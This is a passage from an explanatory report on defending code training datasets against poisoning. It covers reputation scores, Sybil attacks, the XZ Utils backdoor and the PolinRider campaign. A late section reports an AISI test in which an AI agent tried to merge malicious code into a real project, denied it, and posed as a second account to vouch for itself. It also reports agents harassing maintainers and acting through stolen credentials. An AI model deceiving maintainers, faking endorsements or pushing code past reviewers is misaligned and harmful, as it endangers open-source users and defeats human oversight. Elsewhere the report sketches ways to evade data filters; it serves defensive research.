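The last row of the table matters for any filter that judges repositories. About 15 percent of the files in the full dataset appeared in more than one project. For two-thirds of those, or about 10 percent of all files, The Stack v2 listed a different source from the one World of Code identified as the original. A security score or star count for these files describes a project that copied the code, and that project may have no connection to the people who wrote it.

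### Never-modified files

Jahanshahi and Mockus suggest that a file nobody has changed is probably little used. The first version of a program rarely works perfectly, so people who rely on it will usually need to correct something. They recommend favouring code that programmers have revised. They acknowledge that this is a logical inference and that researchers still need to test whether unmodified code is less reliable.

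A poisoned file that an attacker uploads once and never changes would fall into this group. Dropping the whole group would remove that file, but also more than half of either dataset. The attacker could avoid the rule by making one more commit. For example, they could upload a harmless draft and then replace it with the poisoned version, using the message "fix error handling" so that the change looks like a correction.

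### Vulnerable code and deliberate poison

Scorecard and version history mainly measure carelessness and known flaws, so they can help a developer avoid training a model on outdated or insecure code. Jahanshahi and Mockus note that no direct test has yet shown how much a dataset's flaws affect a model's output, but it is reasonable to expect some of them to reappear.

Deliberate poison is harder to find this way, because somebody has to notice a flaw before a vulnerability database or a commit message can record it. A planted repository may have no users to report or fix its insecure code. It then gets 10 out of 10 on the Vulnerabilities check, and its history contains no warning. The poison may also have no code flaw to report, as with Hu and colleagues' changelogs and manual pages, which were prose. A high score therefore does not rule out malice, and a low score is weak evidence of it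 because most honest projects also score low.

Using version history to repair a dataset would also give attackers a new way to poison it. Jahanshahi and Mockus propose replacing old files with corrected versions from any public repository. An attacker could copy a widely used file exactly, then commit a poisoned version and claim in the commit message that it fixes a vulnerability. The method would then treat the honest file as flawed and the poisoned one as a possible replacement. In the full dataset, files with newer versions had nearly two newer versions each on average, so an automated tool would often have to choose between them.

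Accepting only fixes from the original project would help, but World of Code identifies the original by its earliest commit date, so an attacker could make a copy look like the original by backdating its commits. A developer would need to check the date against a platform record, such as when the repository first appeared in GH Archive.

Version history becomes more useful once someone has discovered the poison. If maintainers remove a planted passage and explain why in the commit message, a developer can find the poisoned version's identifier and delete every exact copy from the dataset, including copies in projects that never removed it. But changing a single character gives a file a new identifier, so this search would not find altered copies.

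## Contributor reputation scores and vouching lists

Scorecard rates projects, so an attacker can open a new project and set it up to score well. A contributor score follows an account across projects. Researchers and programmers have designed several such scores, mostly to help maintainers decide how carefully to review a stranger's change. The main designs are based on whom the contributor has worked with, how secure their past work was, or whether a trusted person has approved them.

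### Reputation from collaboration

In *Trusting code in the wild*, Hamer, Imtiaz and colleagues (2024) studied developers who use the programming language Rust. They started from the 1,000 most downloaded Rust packages and the packages these depend on, found GitHub repositories for 1,644 of them, and collected two years of activity. They linked two developers if both had changed the same file within 30 days or if one had reviewed the other's work. The network had 6,949 developers and 26,448 links.

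Hamer and colleagues used a developer's position in this network as a stand-in for reputation. They tried five measures of how central a developer is. The most informative was closeness centrality:

closeness = 1 / (average number of steps to every other developer within reach).

Suppose Ben has worked with Ana, Chen and Dina, and Dina has also worked with Eli. Ben is one step from three people and two steps from Eli. His average distance is 1.25, so his closeness is 0.80. Eli is one step from Dina, two from Ben and three from both Ana and Chen, so his average distance is 2.25 and his closeness is 0.44. Dina scores 0.67, and Ana and Chen score 0.50 each.

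To see whether centrality matches real trust, the researchers surveyed developers who had at least five collaborators in the network, and 285 replied. Only 24 percent said they always or often review changes in the packages they depend on, but 51 percent said a contributor's reputation always or often affects how carefully they review. Each respondent also saw ten named contributors and chose how closely to check each one's code, on a four-step scale from refusing it to accepting it without review.

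Respondents said they would review code less carefully when its developer had higher closeness, but the effect was small. Moving from the lowest possible closeness to the highest shifted the answer by about 0.9 of a step, even among the 93 people who gave different answers for different contributors. For that group, Hamer and colleagues report that their model explained at most 13 percent of the variation in answers, including differences between individual contributors that centrality does not capture. The centrality measures alone explained 6 percent for that group and 2 percent across all 241 people who completed the question.

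The links were also only a rough guide to who knew whom. In 41 percent of cases where the network linked a respondent to a named contributor, the respondent had never heard of that person. The survey recorded whom developers say they trust, so it cannot show whether central developers write safer code.

Closeness is easy to raise if the network counts weak links. Hamer and colleagues counted a rejected pull request as a collaboration if another developer had reviewed or closed it. In the five-person example, a stranger could score 0.50, the same as Ana, by sending Ben a useless change that he then closes. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examined 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had called AI slop, meaning low-quality machine-generated work. Projects closed 97.9 percent of them without merging, and maintainers made about nine in ten of those closures.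 Under the Rust network's rule, each pull request closed by a maintainer would have linked its sender to that maintainer.

Hamer and colleagues suggest counting only accepted pull requests and limiting how many links an account can gain in a given period. They consider shared files harder to fake because changing a project's files requires its maintainers' permission. That is true of the popular packages they studied, but attackers own the repositories they plant in a training corpus. These attackers can add commits under a famous developer's email address and then edit the same files themselves.

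### A score for security habits

In *ARMS* (Actor Reputation Metric Systems), Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues (2025) proposed scoring contributors on their security record. An actor can be a person or, since a 2026 revision, a coding agent. The design has seven security signals (S1 to S7) and three weights (W1 to W3).

| Label | What it measures |
|---|---|
| S1 | Vulnerabilities in the actor's own commits and pull requests, their severity and the time taken to fix them |
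| S2 | Vulnerable dependencies in the actor's projects |
| S3 | Use of code scanning and security alerts |
| S4 | Use of integrity guarantees such as code signing |
| S5 | Use of branch protection |
| S6 | A security policy or a private way to report flaws |
| S7 | Automated workflows that enforce security checks |
| W1 | Use of the package, by downloads, stars and forks |
| W2 | Account age, time spent contributing and number of contributions |
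| W3 | Connections to other contributors and the time taken to form them |

Kalu and colleagues offer one possible formula and plan to compare it with others. For an actor a and a signal s, it adds up the evidence f from each contribution e, giving more weight to widely used packages:

score(s, a) = Norm( Σ W1(e) × f(s, e) ),

where Norm rescales the result to between 0 and 1. The next steps combine the seven scores, using an importance αₛ for each signal, and adjust the total for the actor's history and connections:

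R₀(a) = Σ αₛ × score(s, a)

R₁(a) = R₀(a) × Calibrate(W2(a), W3(a)).

A final step compares R₁ with the scores of other contributors, for example as a percentile.

Signals S3 to S7 mostly describe repository settings, and they count towards a person's score only if that person controls the settings. An attacker controls every setting in a planted repository. If all seven signals counted equally, an attacker with full marks on those five and zero on S1 and S2 would get an R₀ of 5/7, or 0.71. The usage weight W1 should reduce this, since nobody uses the planted code, but it counts stars and forks, which an attacker can buy. If Calibrate returned 0.3 for a new account with no connections, the attacker's score would fall from 0.71 to 0.21, as would the score of an honest beginner with the same settings.

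Kalu and colleagues have not yet reported results. They plan to compare projects that adopted a security practice with similar projects that did not, and to test whether the signals could have predicted known supply-chain attacks. They will also vary the formula to see how much the rankings change, especially for people with short histories. In later studies, they would show invented contributor profiles to maintainers and ask contributors whether being scored would discourage them from taking part.

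The proposal excludes stolen accounts because a score is meaningful only if the same person still controls the account. It aims to cover people who fake a good record, but Kalu and colleagues acknowledge that the signals measure expertise, not intent. Someone who poisons training data may be an excellent programmer with no reported vulnerabilities. Kalu and colleagues also say that no reputation system works against someone who deliberately builds trust over time, as the attacker behind the XZ Utils backdoor did, though they note that this takes substantial resources.

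### Vouching lists

Mitchell Hashimoto, the creator of the terminal program Ghostty, released *Vouch* (2026) in February to deal with plausible but poor AI-written contributions. Each project keeps a plain text file with one username per line and no scores. A username alone means a trusted person has vouched for that user, a minus sign before it means the project has denounced them, and anyone not listed is unknown. A maintainer adds a name by commenting "vouch" or "denounce" on GitHub, and the software can automatically close pull requests from unknown or denounced users. Each project decides whom to vouch for and what effect that has.

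Projects can also use one another's lists, so someone approved in one project can be approved automatically in others. Hashimoto calls this a web of trust and describes the whole system as experimental.

Ghostty itself uses Vouch. Interest grew quickly. Ecosyste.ms' *Vouch* (2026), a page in an index of open-source projects, recorded 3,024 stars within 11 days of the repository's creation, though stars do not measure how many projects adopted it. Another programmer, rosslazer, soon built an index, described in *Show HN*, that collects Vouch lists from across GitHub and combines them into one score per user, giving more weight to vouches from repositories with many stars. rosslazer next planned to let projects approve contributors automatically from that score. An attacker could exploit this by buying stars for a repository and listing fake accounts in its vouch file.

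Vouching is one of several ways projects restricted outsiders in 2026. Chiang (2026) describes in *AI 時代開源專案收緊的外部貢獻入口* how GitHub let maintainers cap the number of pull requests a user can have open. In October, GitHub added automatic exemptions for accounts above a chosen age or with enough merged pull requests in the project. Chiang argues that such limits reduce the volume of poor contributions but do not solve the problem of trust, because many supply-chain attacks come through people or accounts that a project already trusts. This objection also applies to Vouch, which is designed to let trusted people through.

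A developer assembling training data could easily collect vouch lists, since they are plain text. But a vouch means only that one project is willing to consider someone's changes, so it is weak evidence about that person's other repositories. The lists also would not cover people who have never contributed to a project that keeps one.

### Author standing as a reading filter

GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, uses an author's standing to decide what a coding agent may read. The aim is to stop strangers from planting instructions in comments that the agent will encounter. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes five levels:

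- **Merged:** pull requests that maintainers have merged, and commits on the project's main branch.
- **Approved:** content from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories.
- **Unapproved:** content from past and first-time contributors.
- **None:** content from anonymous users and first-time users with no history.
- **Blocked:** content from users the project has blocked.

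A maintainer sets a minimum level for each agent. An agent that reviews code might see only merged material, while one that sorts bug reports needs to read what less established users write. Maintainers can raise a single comment to the approved level with a label or a thumbs-up. A thumbs-down overrides both, and blocking overrides everything else.

The filter lets a maintainer trust one useful comment without trusting everything its author writes. GitHub Next warns that if someone takes over a maintainer's account, the filter will still mark comments from that account as approved.

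The levels are less useful for a training corpus, because they depend on the agent's owner having already chosen a trustworthy repository. The Stack v3 contains files from the main branch of each crawled repository, so all of them would count as merged, including those in an attacker's own project. A developer would first have to decide which maintainers' approval to accept.

### Reputation bots in practice

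Archestra, a software start-up, tried to score contributors after AI-generated messages flooded its repository. Iskhakov (2026) reports in *Let's talk about AI slop* that a task with a $900 reward attracted 253 comments, many of them pointless plans from bots. Another task drew 27 pull requests, mostly from people who had not tried testing their code. One employee spent half a day each week clearing up.

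The company's first bot calculated reputation from merged pull requests and a few other signals. It helped the team tell contributors apart but did not stop the spam. A second bot, the "AI sheriff", closed pull requests automatically, including a few legitimate ones. Archestra then blocked everyone who had not completed an onboarding process with rules on AI use and a CAPTCHA, a test meant to stop automated sign-ups. Iskhakov does not say how many people either bot misjudged.

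Archestra used a GitHub setting that limits comments and pull requests to prior contributors. GitHub counts someone as a prior contributor if a commit on the main branch lists their account as its author, so Archestra's software admits approved newcomers by writing a small commit in their name. Prior-contributor status can therefore look like GitHub's own record but rest on an author field filled in by whoever makes the commit. An outsider could not do this in Archestra's repository without permission to change it, but could use the same method to add respected names to a planted repository.

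Microsoft's *Tutorial 53* describes a more elaborate checker with 12 signals, such as opening 20 repositories within 90 days of joining or reporting issues in five projects within a week. Two serious signals give an account a high risk rating, and one serious or three moderate signals give it a medium rating. The tool found a network of five linked accounts, one of which had posted in 72 repositories in seven days. Microsoft added new signals after the tool missed a quieter account that had copied a whole project and posted only one proposal. Microsoft warns that honest people who work on shared technical standards can look suspicious because they post in many projects.

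A data poisoner can be even less conspicuous. A single repository with 250 files would not cross any of the published thresholds if its owner posted nothing elsewhere. An attacker who needed 5,000 repositories could spread them over 556 accounts, with at most nine on each. If the repositories had varied names and subjects, each account would trigger at most the moderate signal for having no followers, and the tool would rate it low risk.

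Earning a contribution history is also becoming easier. Neil (2026), a maintainer, explains in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* that people can ask a model to find projects, look for problems in them and submit fixes. The post mentions a contributor whose account had shown almost no activity from late 2018 until a few weeks earlier. Such an account passes an age test, and AI can quickly fill in the recent activity. Getting work merged is harder. Projects merged only 11 of the 1,786 slop pull requests, but that sample contains only work that maintainers recognised as slop, so it leaves out any machine-written changes they accepted without noticing.

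### Why fake accounts defeat some scores

Any score that draws on other accounts is a target for Sybil attacks. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that without a central authority to verify identities, one attacker can always pose as several people, except under unrealistic conditions. One of the paper's proofs covers systems that accept any account vouched for by enough accepted accounts. If three are enough, an attacker who gets three accounts accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. Requiring ten makes the attack harder to start, but an attacker who gets ten accounts accepted can still add any number more.

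Tests such as puzzles have a similar weakness. If a system tests accounts at different times, the attacker can use the same computer or person to pass the test for each one. Douceur concludes that the system would have to test all accounts at once, which is impractical on a large scale. GitHub is a central authority of a sort, but it does not prevent one person from holding many accounts.

Vouch partly prevents chains of vouching because, by default, only people with a role in the project can vouch. A newly approved contributor therefore cannot bring in others. Importing lists from other projects weakens this protection, because those projects can then add names.

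In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved that no symmetric reputation score can resist attacks by fake accounts (Sybil attacks), except trivial scores that give everybody the same result. A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links between accounts and not on whose accounts they are, so that swapping two accounts' places also swaps their scores. Closeness centrality is one example.

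To prove this, suppose Ben scores higher than the attacker. The attacker creates a fake duplicate of every account in the network, including Ben's, and gives the duplicates the same links to one another. The real and fake halves now look identical, so a symmetric score must give Ben and the fake Ben the same result. The attacker, who controls the fake Ben, now has an account that scores as high as Ben's. The same argument works for whichever account has the highest score.

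An attacker can often succeed with much less effort. In the five-person network, suppose Eli is the attacker and creates four fake accounts, each linked only to Eli. Eli's closeness rises above everyone else's, because half the accounts in the network are now one step from Eli.

A score can instead start from a chosen account. Suppose a developer trusts Ben, and each link between two people can carry as much trust as the number of changes they have merged for each other: 4 between Ben and Dina, 3 between Ben and Ana, 2 between Ben and Chen, and 1 between Dina and Eli. An account's score is the most trust that can flow to it from Ben, known as the maximum flow.

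| Account | Closeness before | Closeness with four fakes | Flow from Ben before | Flow from Ben with four fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 0.80 | 0.47 | Starting point | Starting point |
| Dina | 0.67 | 0.57 | 4 | 4 |
| Ana | 0.50 | 0.33 | 3 | 3 |
| Chen | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2 | 2 |
| Eli, the attacker | 0.44 | 0.62 | 1 | 1 |
| Each fake account | None | 0.40 | None | 1 |

All trust that reaches Eli or the fake accounts must pass through the link between Dina and Eli, which carries 1. Eli can add any number of links among the fake accounts without increasing that amount. To score higher, Eli needs Dina, or someone else whom Ben's trust already reaches, to accept more of Eli's work.

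But the table also shows a weakness for data filtering. Each fake account scores as much as Eli, so a threshold of 1 would admit all of them. A developer could instead fix the amount of trust, so that Eli and the fakes shared a total of 1. Even then, an attack that fits in one repository would need only one accepted account. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) later set out stronger requirements than Cheng and Friedman's, so a score that flows from trusted accounts is not automatically safe.

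The result also depends on the starting accounts. For a corpus of public code, a developer might start from the maintainers of a few hundred well-known projects. An attacker who took over one of those accounts could pass trust to any number of others.

### Honest people with short histories

The most serious objection to strict scores is that most honest authors have little history. Even among contributors to the most downloaded Rust packages, the median developer in Hamer and colleagues' network had two collaborators, so a rule that required three would exclude at least half of them. 111 developers had no collaborators, so closeness could not distinguish them from a new fake account. Developers of ordinary GitHub projects, many of whom work alone, would probably score worse.

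A system can hardly avoid distrusting newcomers when accounts are free and easy to replace, as they are on GitHub. If it gave new accounts the benefit of the doubt, anyone with a bad record could open another account and start again. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) describes an earlier result by Friedman and Resnick, who showed that cheap pseudonyms force a community to distrust newcomers and that this is inefficient. Their solution is a free identity that its owner cannot replace.

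Many methods that look for clusters of fake accounts assume that honest people have plenty of links to one another and few to the fakes. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* notes that some of these methods fail against attacks at the edge of a network, where honest beginners are also found.

Building a record may be getting harder for beginners. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests* (2026) followed tasks that popular projects had marked as suitable for beginners. The share of newcomers' pull requests that projects merged fell from 61.9 to 42.2 percent. The size and form of a newcomer's first submission did not predict whether maintainers accepted it. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) points out that most contributors act in good faith, and that the high barriers of earlier years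 kept people out.

A data filter would give these people less recourse than a project's own rules do. A rejected contributor can ask a maintainer to reconsider, but a developer whose small public repository is left out of a company's training set will not know, and so has no reason to collect the vouches or collaborators that would get it in. An attacker who knows the rule can prepare for it, so a strict threshold removes many honest developers along with the least patient attackers. The threshold could also narrow the range of code a model learns from, as the five-star rule did in Huang and colleagues' test. Trust that starts from famous projects would favour the languages and fields those projects cover.

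Kalu and colleagues recommend treating missing evidence about a contributor as unknown, and checking that contributor more closely instead of rejecting them. A maintainer can do this for one pull request, but a developer with 173 million repositories would have to automate it, perhaps by running a content detector only on code from authors without a record. If the detector were as accurate as DeTBadCode was in its own tests, these authors would lose about a twelfth of their files instead of all of them, but ordinary-looking triggers would still get through.

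Keeping only a random tenth of the files from unknown authors would be simpler, but it would discard nine-tenths of the honest code in that group. An attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents in the training set could compensate by publishing about 2,500, which would fit in a single repository.

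## Trust earned and then abused: XZ Utils and an AI agent in 2026

An attacker can avoid the penalties on unknown authors by doing honest work first. The best-documented example is XZ Utils, a compression library that many Linux systems use. Someone using the name Jia Tan and the GitHub account JiaT75 contributed useful changes for more than two years, became a maintainer, and then planted a backdoor, in the older software security sense of a hidden way into a computer.

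### From the first patch to the backdoor

The JiaT75 account dates from 26 January 2021, according to Securelist, Kaspersky's security research site. Most of the later dates come from *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). On 29 October 2021 Jia Tan emailed a first patch, a small settings file for text editors, to the project's mailing list. More harmless patches followed. On 7 February 2022 Lasse Collin, who ran XZ Utils as an unpaid hobby, merged the first patch recorded under Jia Tan's email address.

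On 22 April 2022 someone using the name Jigar Kumar complained that Jia Tan's patches were taking too long, although Collin had already accepted four. In May and June, Kumar and a second correspondent, Dennis Ens, pressed Collin to bring in a new maintainer. Many of the email addresses used in this campaign appear nowhere else online, even in leaks of stolen data, so they were probably fake. On 29 June Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

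By 30 December 2022 Jia Tan could merge changes without Collin, and first published a release on 18 March 2023. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) dates that release three months earlier. In June 2023 another little-known contributor supplied a performance feature that the backdoor later relied on. The feature may have been a genuine improvement.

On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added the hidden code to the repository, disguised as test files, and published version 5.6.0 the next day. A revised version followed on 9 March. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor on 28 March while investigating why remote logins were using so much processor time. By then Debian and Fedora, two major Linux distributions, had included the new versions in their test editions. The backdoor would have let the attacker run commands on affected machines without logging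 in. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used it.

### What the signals would have shown

The table gives the account's age to the nearest month. Most of the centrality and Scorecard entries come from applying the rules described earlier to the project's history. But the final Scorecard entry is an actual result that jvt.me's *What can we learn about the backdooring of xz/liblzma* (2024) reported on the day of the public warning.

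| Date | Account age | Accepted work in XZ Utils | Centrality | Scorecard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2021, first patch | 9 months | None | None in this project | No GitHub repository to scan |
| 22 April 2022, first complaint | 15 months | Four patches | Linked to Collin | No GitHub repository to scan |
| 30 December 2022, merges changes alone | 23 months | Regular patches | Rising | Repository too new to pass Maintained |
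| 18 March 2023, first release | 26 months | Regular patches and a release | Rising | Likely to score well on Maintained |
| 23 February 2024, adds the backdoor | 37 months | About 500 commits | Near a peak | Likely to score well on Maintained |
| 29 March 2024, public warning | 38 months | About 500 commits | Near a peak | 0 on Code-Review and Branch-Protection |

Every signal about Jia Tan improved as the attack approached. An ARMS score, which combines a contributor's security record, experience and connections, would probably have risen too, because nobody had yet reported a vulnerability in Jia Tan's work. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) identifies a suspicious JiaT75 commit from November 2021, but it remains unclear whether that commit was related to the backdoor.

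A data filter that required authors to have a two-year-old account and accepted work in an established project would have let JiaT75 through on 26 January 2023, 13 months before the backdoor. If the filter selected files by author, it would also have let through anything in JiaT75's own repositories. Someone poisoning training data could therefore stop much earlier than Jia Tan did, because they would need a few accepted patches but not control of the project or a campaign against its maintainer.

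The attacker's work would also have improved the project's score. Przymus and Durieux describe XZ Utils as stagnant before Jia Tan arrived, and the Maintained check rewards regular commits regardless of who makes them.

The two zeros in the last row reflect a real weakness. Scorecard found that 29 of the last 30 changes had no review, so one person could add code without anyone else's approval. But these scores are too common to identify an attack. Most of the npm repositories that Zahan and Williams examined also scored 0 on each check, so a filter strict enough to reject XZ Utils would have rejected most of them too.

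The clearest early warning was that Jia Tan's supporters had no visible history. None of these scores would have caught that, because they cover people who contribute code, and the supporters only sent emails.

### Searching the history afterwards

In *Beneath the Mask*, Nealon (2025) tested whether contributor records could have exposed JiaT75. Nealon searched for two patterns in GitHub data from XZ Utils and 19 other projects connected with systemd, the program that starts and manages services on many Linux systems.

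Of 1,996 people who had opened pull requests, 40 had merged at least one of their own without anyone else reviewing it. Nealon kept those who had done so within two years of their first contribution, then removed people who had started more than four years ago and a few irregular records. That left JiaT75 and three others. JiaT75 had merged their own unreviewed pull request 10 months after first contributing.

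Nealon then searched for people who had written more than 5 percent of a project's commits but had been present for less than 20 percent of its history. With the same four-year limit, this search also found JiaT75 and three others. JiaT75 had written 17.4 percent of the commits in XZ Utils over 12.5 percent of its history.

The two searches flagged five honest contributors in total, one of whom appeared in both. Nealon found an innocent explanation for each. For example, the person who appeared in both searches had taken over a project after meeting its previous maintainer in person.

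Three false alarms among about 2,000 people, or about 1,500 per million, would be a small loss for a data filter. But Nealon set the thresholds after seeing JiaT75's record, and the data contained only one known attacker, so we cannot use the study to estimate how many other attackers the searches would catch. An attacker who knew about the first search could avoid it by having a second account approve each change.

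The search for unreviewed merges could in principle have flagged JiaT75 in December 2022, 14 months before the backdoor. The other search used JiaT75's complete record, which did not exist until the attack was over. Both searches look for newcomers who quickly gain influence in an established project, so neither would help with the many repositories that have only one contributor.

Welsh, Finnsson and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains*, looked for changes in Jia Tan's behaviour over time. Jia Tan's changes to a file averaged 132 lines, compared with 47 for Collin's, and the largest came around the time of the backdoor. Jia Tan's centrality also peaked around key stages of the attack. When the researchers sorted Jia Tan's messages by writing style, two groups fitted best, which might mean that two people shared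 the account.

These results are suggestive, but Welsh and colleagues compared Jia Tan's commits mainly with one other person's, so the comparison gives no false positive rate. Jia Tan had also sent harmless code at unusual hours, which makes the odd timing of the malicious commits less informative.

Hamer and colleagues found that the Rust developers they surveyed trusted central contributors slightly more than others. But Welsh and colleagues treat a rise in a person's influence, combined with other changes, as a reason to look more closely. A filter that favoured central authors would have given Jia Tan's work the most weight when it was most dangerous.

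### A backdoor partly outside the repository

Part of the XZ backdoor was never in the project's repository. In his warning to the Openwall mailing list, Freund wrote that one portion was "solely in the distributed tarballs" (Openwall, 2024), the packaged release files that Linux distributions use to build software. The hidden code was in the repository's test files, but the altered build script that activated it was only in the tarballs. Release tarballs often contain extra build files, so the difference did not look suspicious.

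A corpus built from repositories, such as The Stack v3, would not have included that script. Its quality filters would probably also have removed the test files, because they held binary data. But a dataset built from release packages in early 2024 could have included the script. Stars, commit histories and most Scorecard checks describe the repository, so they would not have helped anyone detect it.

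Someone poisoning training data taken from repositories would have to put the poison where maintainers can read it, but the poison would not have to run. Freund found the XZ backdoor because it slowed down logins, and a false statement in a manual page would not cause any such slowdown.

Jia Tan was well placed to add such text. Przymus and Durieux found that most of the lines Jia Tan changed were in documentation and translations, which built credibility without attracting much scrutiny. Hu and colleagues' most effective poison was also prose of this kind. Only eight of Jia Tan's commits were malicious, so a reviewer checking a random sample would probably have seen ordinary work.

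Cleaning up would be harder for a dataset than it was for the project. Collin had to review nearly three years of commits. Securelist counts more than 500 patches by JiaT75 across several GitHub projects. To remove them all from a training set, a developer would need to know who wrote each change, which The Stack v3 does not record.

### An AI agent that vouched for itself

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project without first earning any trust. It was taking part in a test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) of how well models can attack simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, covers 122 test runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Claude Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model for security work, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took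 two. Most of the 19 were connected actions by a single Mythos 5 agent.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In some runs, incorrect instructions made the task look impossible to solve as intended. Nobody had told the agents to deceive people or forbidden them to do so. AISI cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

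The agent wrongly concluded that a small network-scanning project was connected to the test and spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code merged into it, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). Its pull request also contained a working bug fix, so the change looked useful.

Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student, read the code and warned the maintainer publicly. Reuters (2026) reports that the agent denied the accusation, then used a second account to pose as an engineer in Germany who supported the change. According to a passage of AISI's technical report reproduced by Willison (2026), the first account thanked the second for its "independent verification". A summary of the model's reasoning shows that it planned to wait a few minutes between the two comments so they would not look coordinated.

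Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was wrong. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), he ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed it was malicious. The maintainer rejected the change. AISI found no resulting harm, but noted that in several cases the margin between success and failure was narrow, and that the outcome depended on human vigilance.

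Simple reputation checks would have worked well here. The agent created both accounts during the tests, so they were at most a few days old. A minimum account age would have excluded them, and a project using Vouch could have closed the pull request automatically. The second account's endorsement was a small Sybil attack, and it would not have raised a reputation score if trust had to start from the maintainer.

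But the same checks would have given little weight to Demir, who raised the alarm. He was an outsider looking for projects to help with to improve his job prospects. His warning was useful because anyone could test it by reading the code.

### The cost of earning trust

Jia Tan took almost 28 months to go from the first patch to the backdoor, and made about 500 commits to XZ Utils in total, judging by Nealon's figures. If each commit took two hours, they would add up to about 1,000 hours, or half a year of full-time work, not counting emails, code reviews and releases. The AISI agent spent less than two days on its attempt, which failed.

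Przymus and Durieux found signs that Jia Tan had used tools to correct grammar and translate text, and they argue that language models could make such an attack take even less work. They suggest crediting automated changes to the tool that made them, so that a person cannot build a reputation from them. That would require contributors to admit using the tool, which an attacker would not do.

The waiting is harder to shorten, because accounts age in real time and maintainers decide when to hand over control. But an attacker can wait in many projects at once. If someone uses agents to run 100 identities in 100 projects, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of becoming a maintainer, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. At 5 percent each, it is over 99 percent. The real chances are unknown, and the outcomes would not be fully independent, because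 discovering one identity could expose the others.

People built reputations artificially before coding agents existed. Gooding's *OpenSSF Warns of Reputation Farming Leveraging Closed GitHub Issues and PRs* (2024) describes accounts that inflated their status by interacting with closed discussions. Agents can now also write code that projects accept. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) reports that an agent calling itself Kai Gritun emailed the maintainer of PouchDB, a JavaScript database. It said it was an autonomous agent, claimed at least six merged pull requests in another project, and offered to work on important software. The security company Socket warned that agents submitting code in large numbers could prepare the way for later attacks.

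Agents can also pressure maintainers, as the fake correspondents did with Collin. In February 2026 a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month, rejected an agent's code. The agent then published an article attacking the maintainer, who describes it in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026). Kalu and colleagues classify both this incident and XZ Utils as reputation spoofing. An important difference is that Jia Tan's early contributions were good enough to accept.

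In another case, Williamson (2026) told developers of the Linux distribution Fedora in May that an AI system had been acting through an existing contributor's accounts. The contributor said someone had stolen his credentials. It's FOSS reports that the agent submitted an incorrect fix to Fedora's installer and kept answering a maintainer's objections until the maintainer merged it. The team later reversed the fix, but two related changes had already gone out in a release.

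These cases show that agents can get work accepted and can argue for longer than a busy volunteer may be willing to. None of them shows an agent building a good record in order to abuse it later. In *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, Chiang (2026) argues that projects need more people to review changes and better control over permissions. AI may help with review, as it did when Demir used it to check the code.

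For a data filter, the date of a contributor's earliest accepted work may therefore become more informative than the amount of work, because an agent can write 500 commits in a month but cannot go back and have a maintainer merge one in 2019. An attacker starting with a new account would find it difficult to pass a filter that relied on old, platform-recorded contributions. However, the filter would also exclude every honest programmer who started recently, and it would give attackers more reason to steal old accounts.

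## Stolen accounts and rewritten commits: the PolinRider campaign

An attacker who steals an old account immediately gains the kind of reputation that Jia Tan spent years building. In 2026, hackers linked to North Korea reached the accounts of more than 2,000 programmers in a campaign that researchers call PolinRider. They wanted passwords, browser logins and cryptocurrency. News reports use "poisoned" to mean that the affected repositories carry malware, and none suggests that the hackers were trying to influence a language model. The method would still suit an attacker who wanted to poison training data, because it put new code into established repositories under their owners' names.

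### How the campaign spread

OpenSourceMalware, a group that tracks malicious open-source code, first described PolinRider in March 2026, when it knew of 675 infected repositories. Its count reached 1,951 by April (*PolinRider DPRK Attack Expands Across GitHub*, 2026) and 4,367 by 9 July (*PolinRider Confirmed Footprint Grows 6.5x Since March*, 2026). In November the security company Apiiro counted at least 7,609 repositories under 2,330 accounts (ThreatRoundup, *PolinRider Has Poisoned 7,600 GitHub Repos, and Ethereum Steers It*, 2026). The hackers infected 2,040 of these repositories between 27 October and 6 November. Two different teams made these counts, so they do not give a reliable growth rate. OpenSourceMalware thinks its own figures are too low, because code searches miss deleted repositories and branches other than the main one.

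Many infections began with a fake job offer. In one case, OpenSourceMalware reports, an invented company called ShoeVista asked applicants to build an online shoe shop from a template. The template relied on a malicious package that ran when the applicant built the project. The malware could then use the computer owner's GitHub access to change their other repositories. The hackers also took over some accounts directly, for example by registering expired domains, according to ThaiCERT's *PolinRider Campaign Found Distributing 108 Malicious Packages and Browser Extensions* (2026). Two-factor authentication does little against malware on a computer where the owner has already logged in.

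OpenSourceMalware found 2,417 infected repositories in its July search, and 94 percent of the infections were in configuration files, which control how tools build a project. Programmers often copy these files from templates and seldom read them. A later version of the malware is a 58-line Python program that sits in a test file or a small folder of helper code. The security company SafeDep found it in 375 repositories under 260 accounts, according to *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories* (The Hacker News, 2026).

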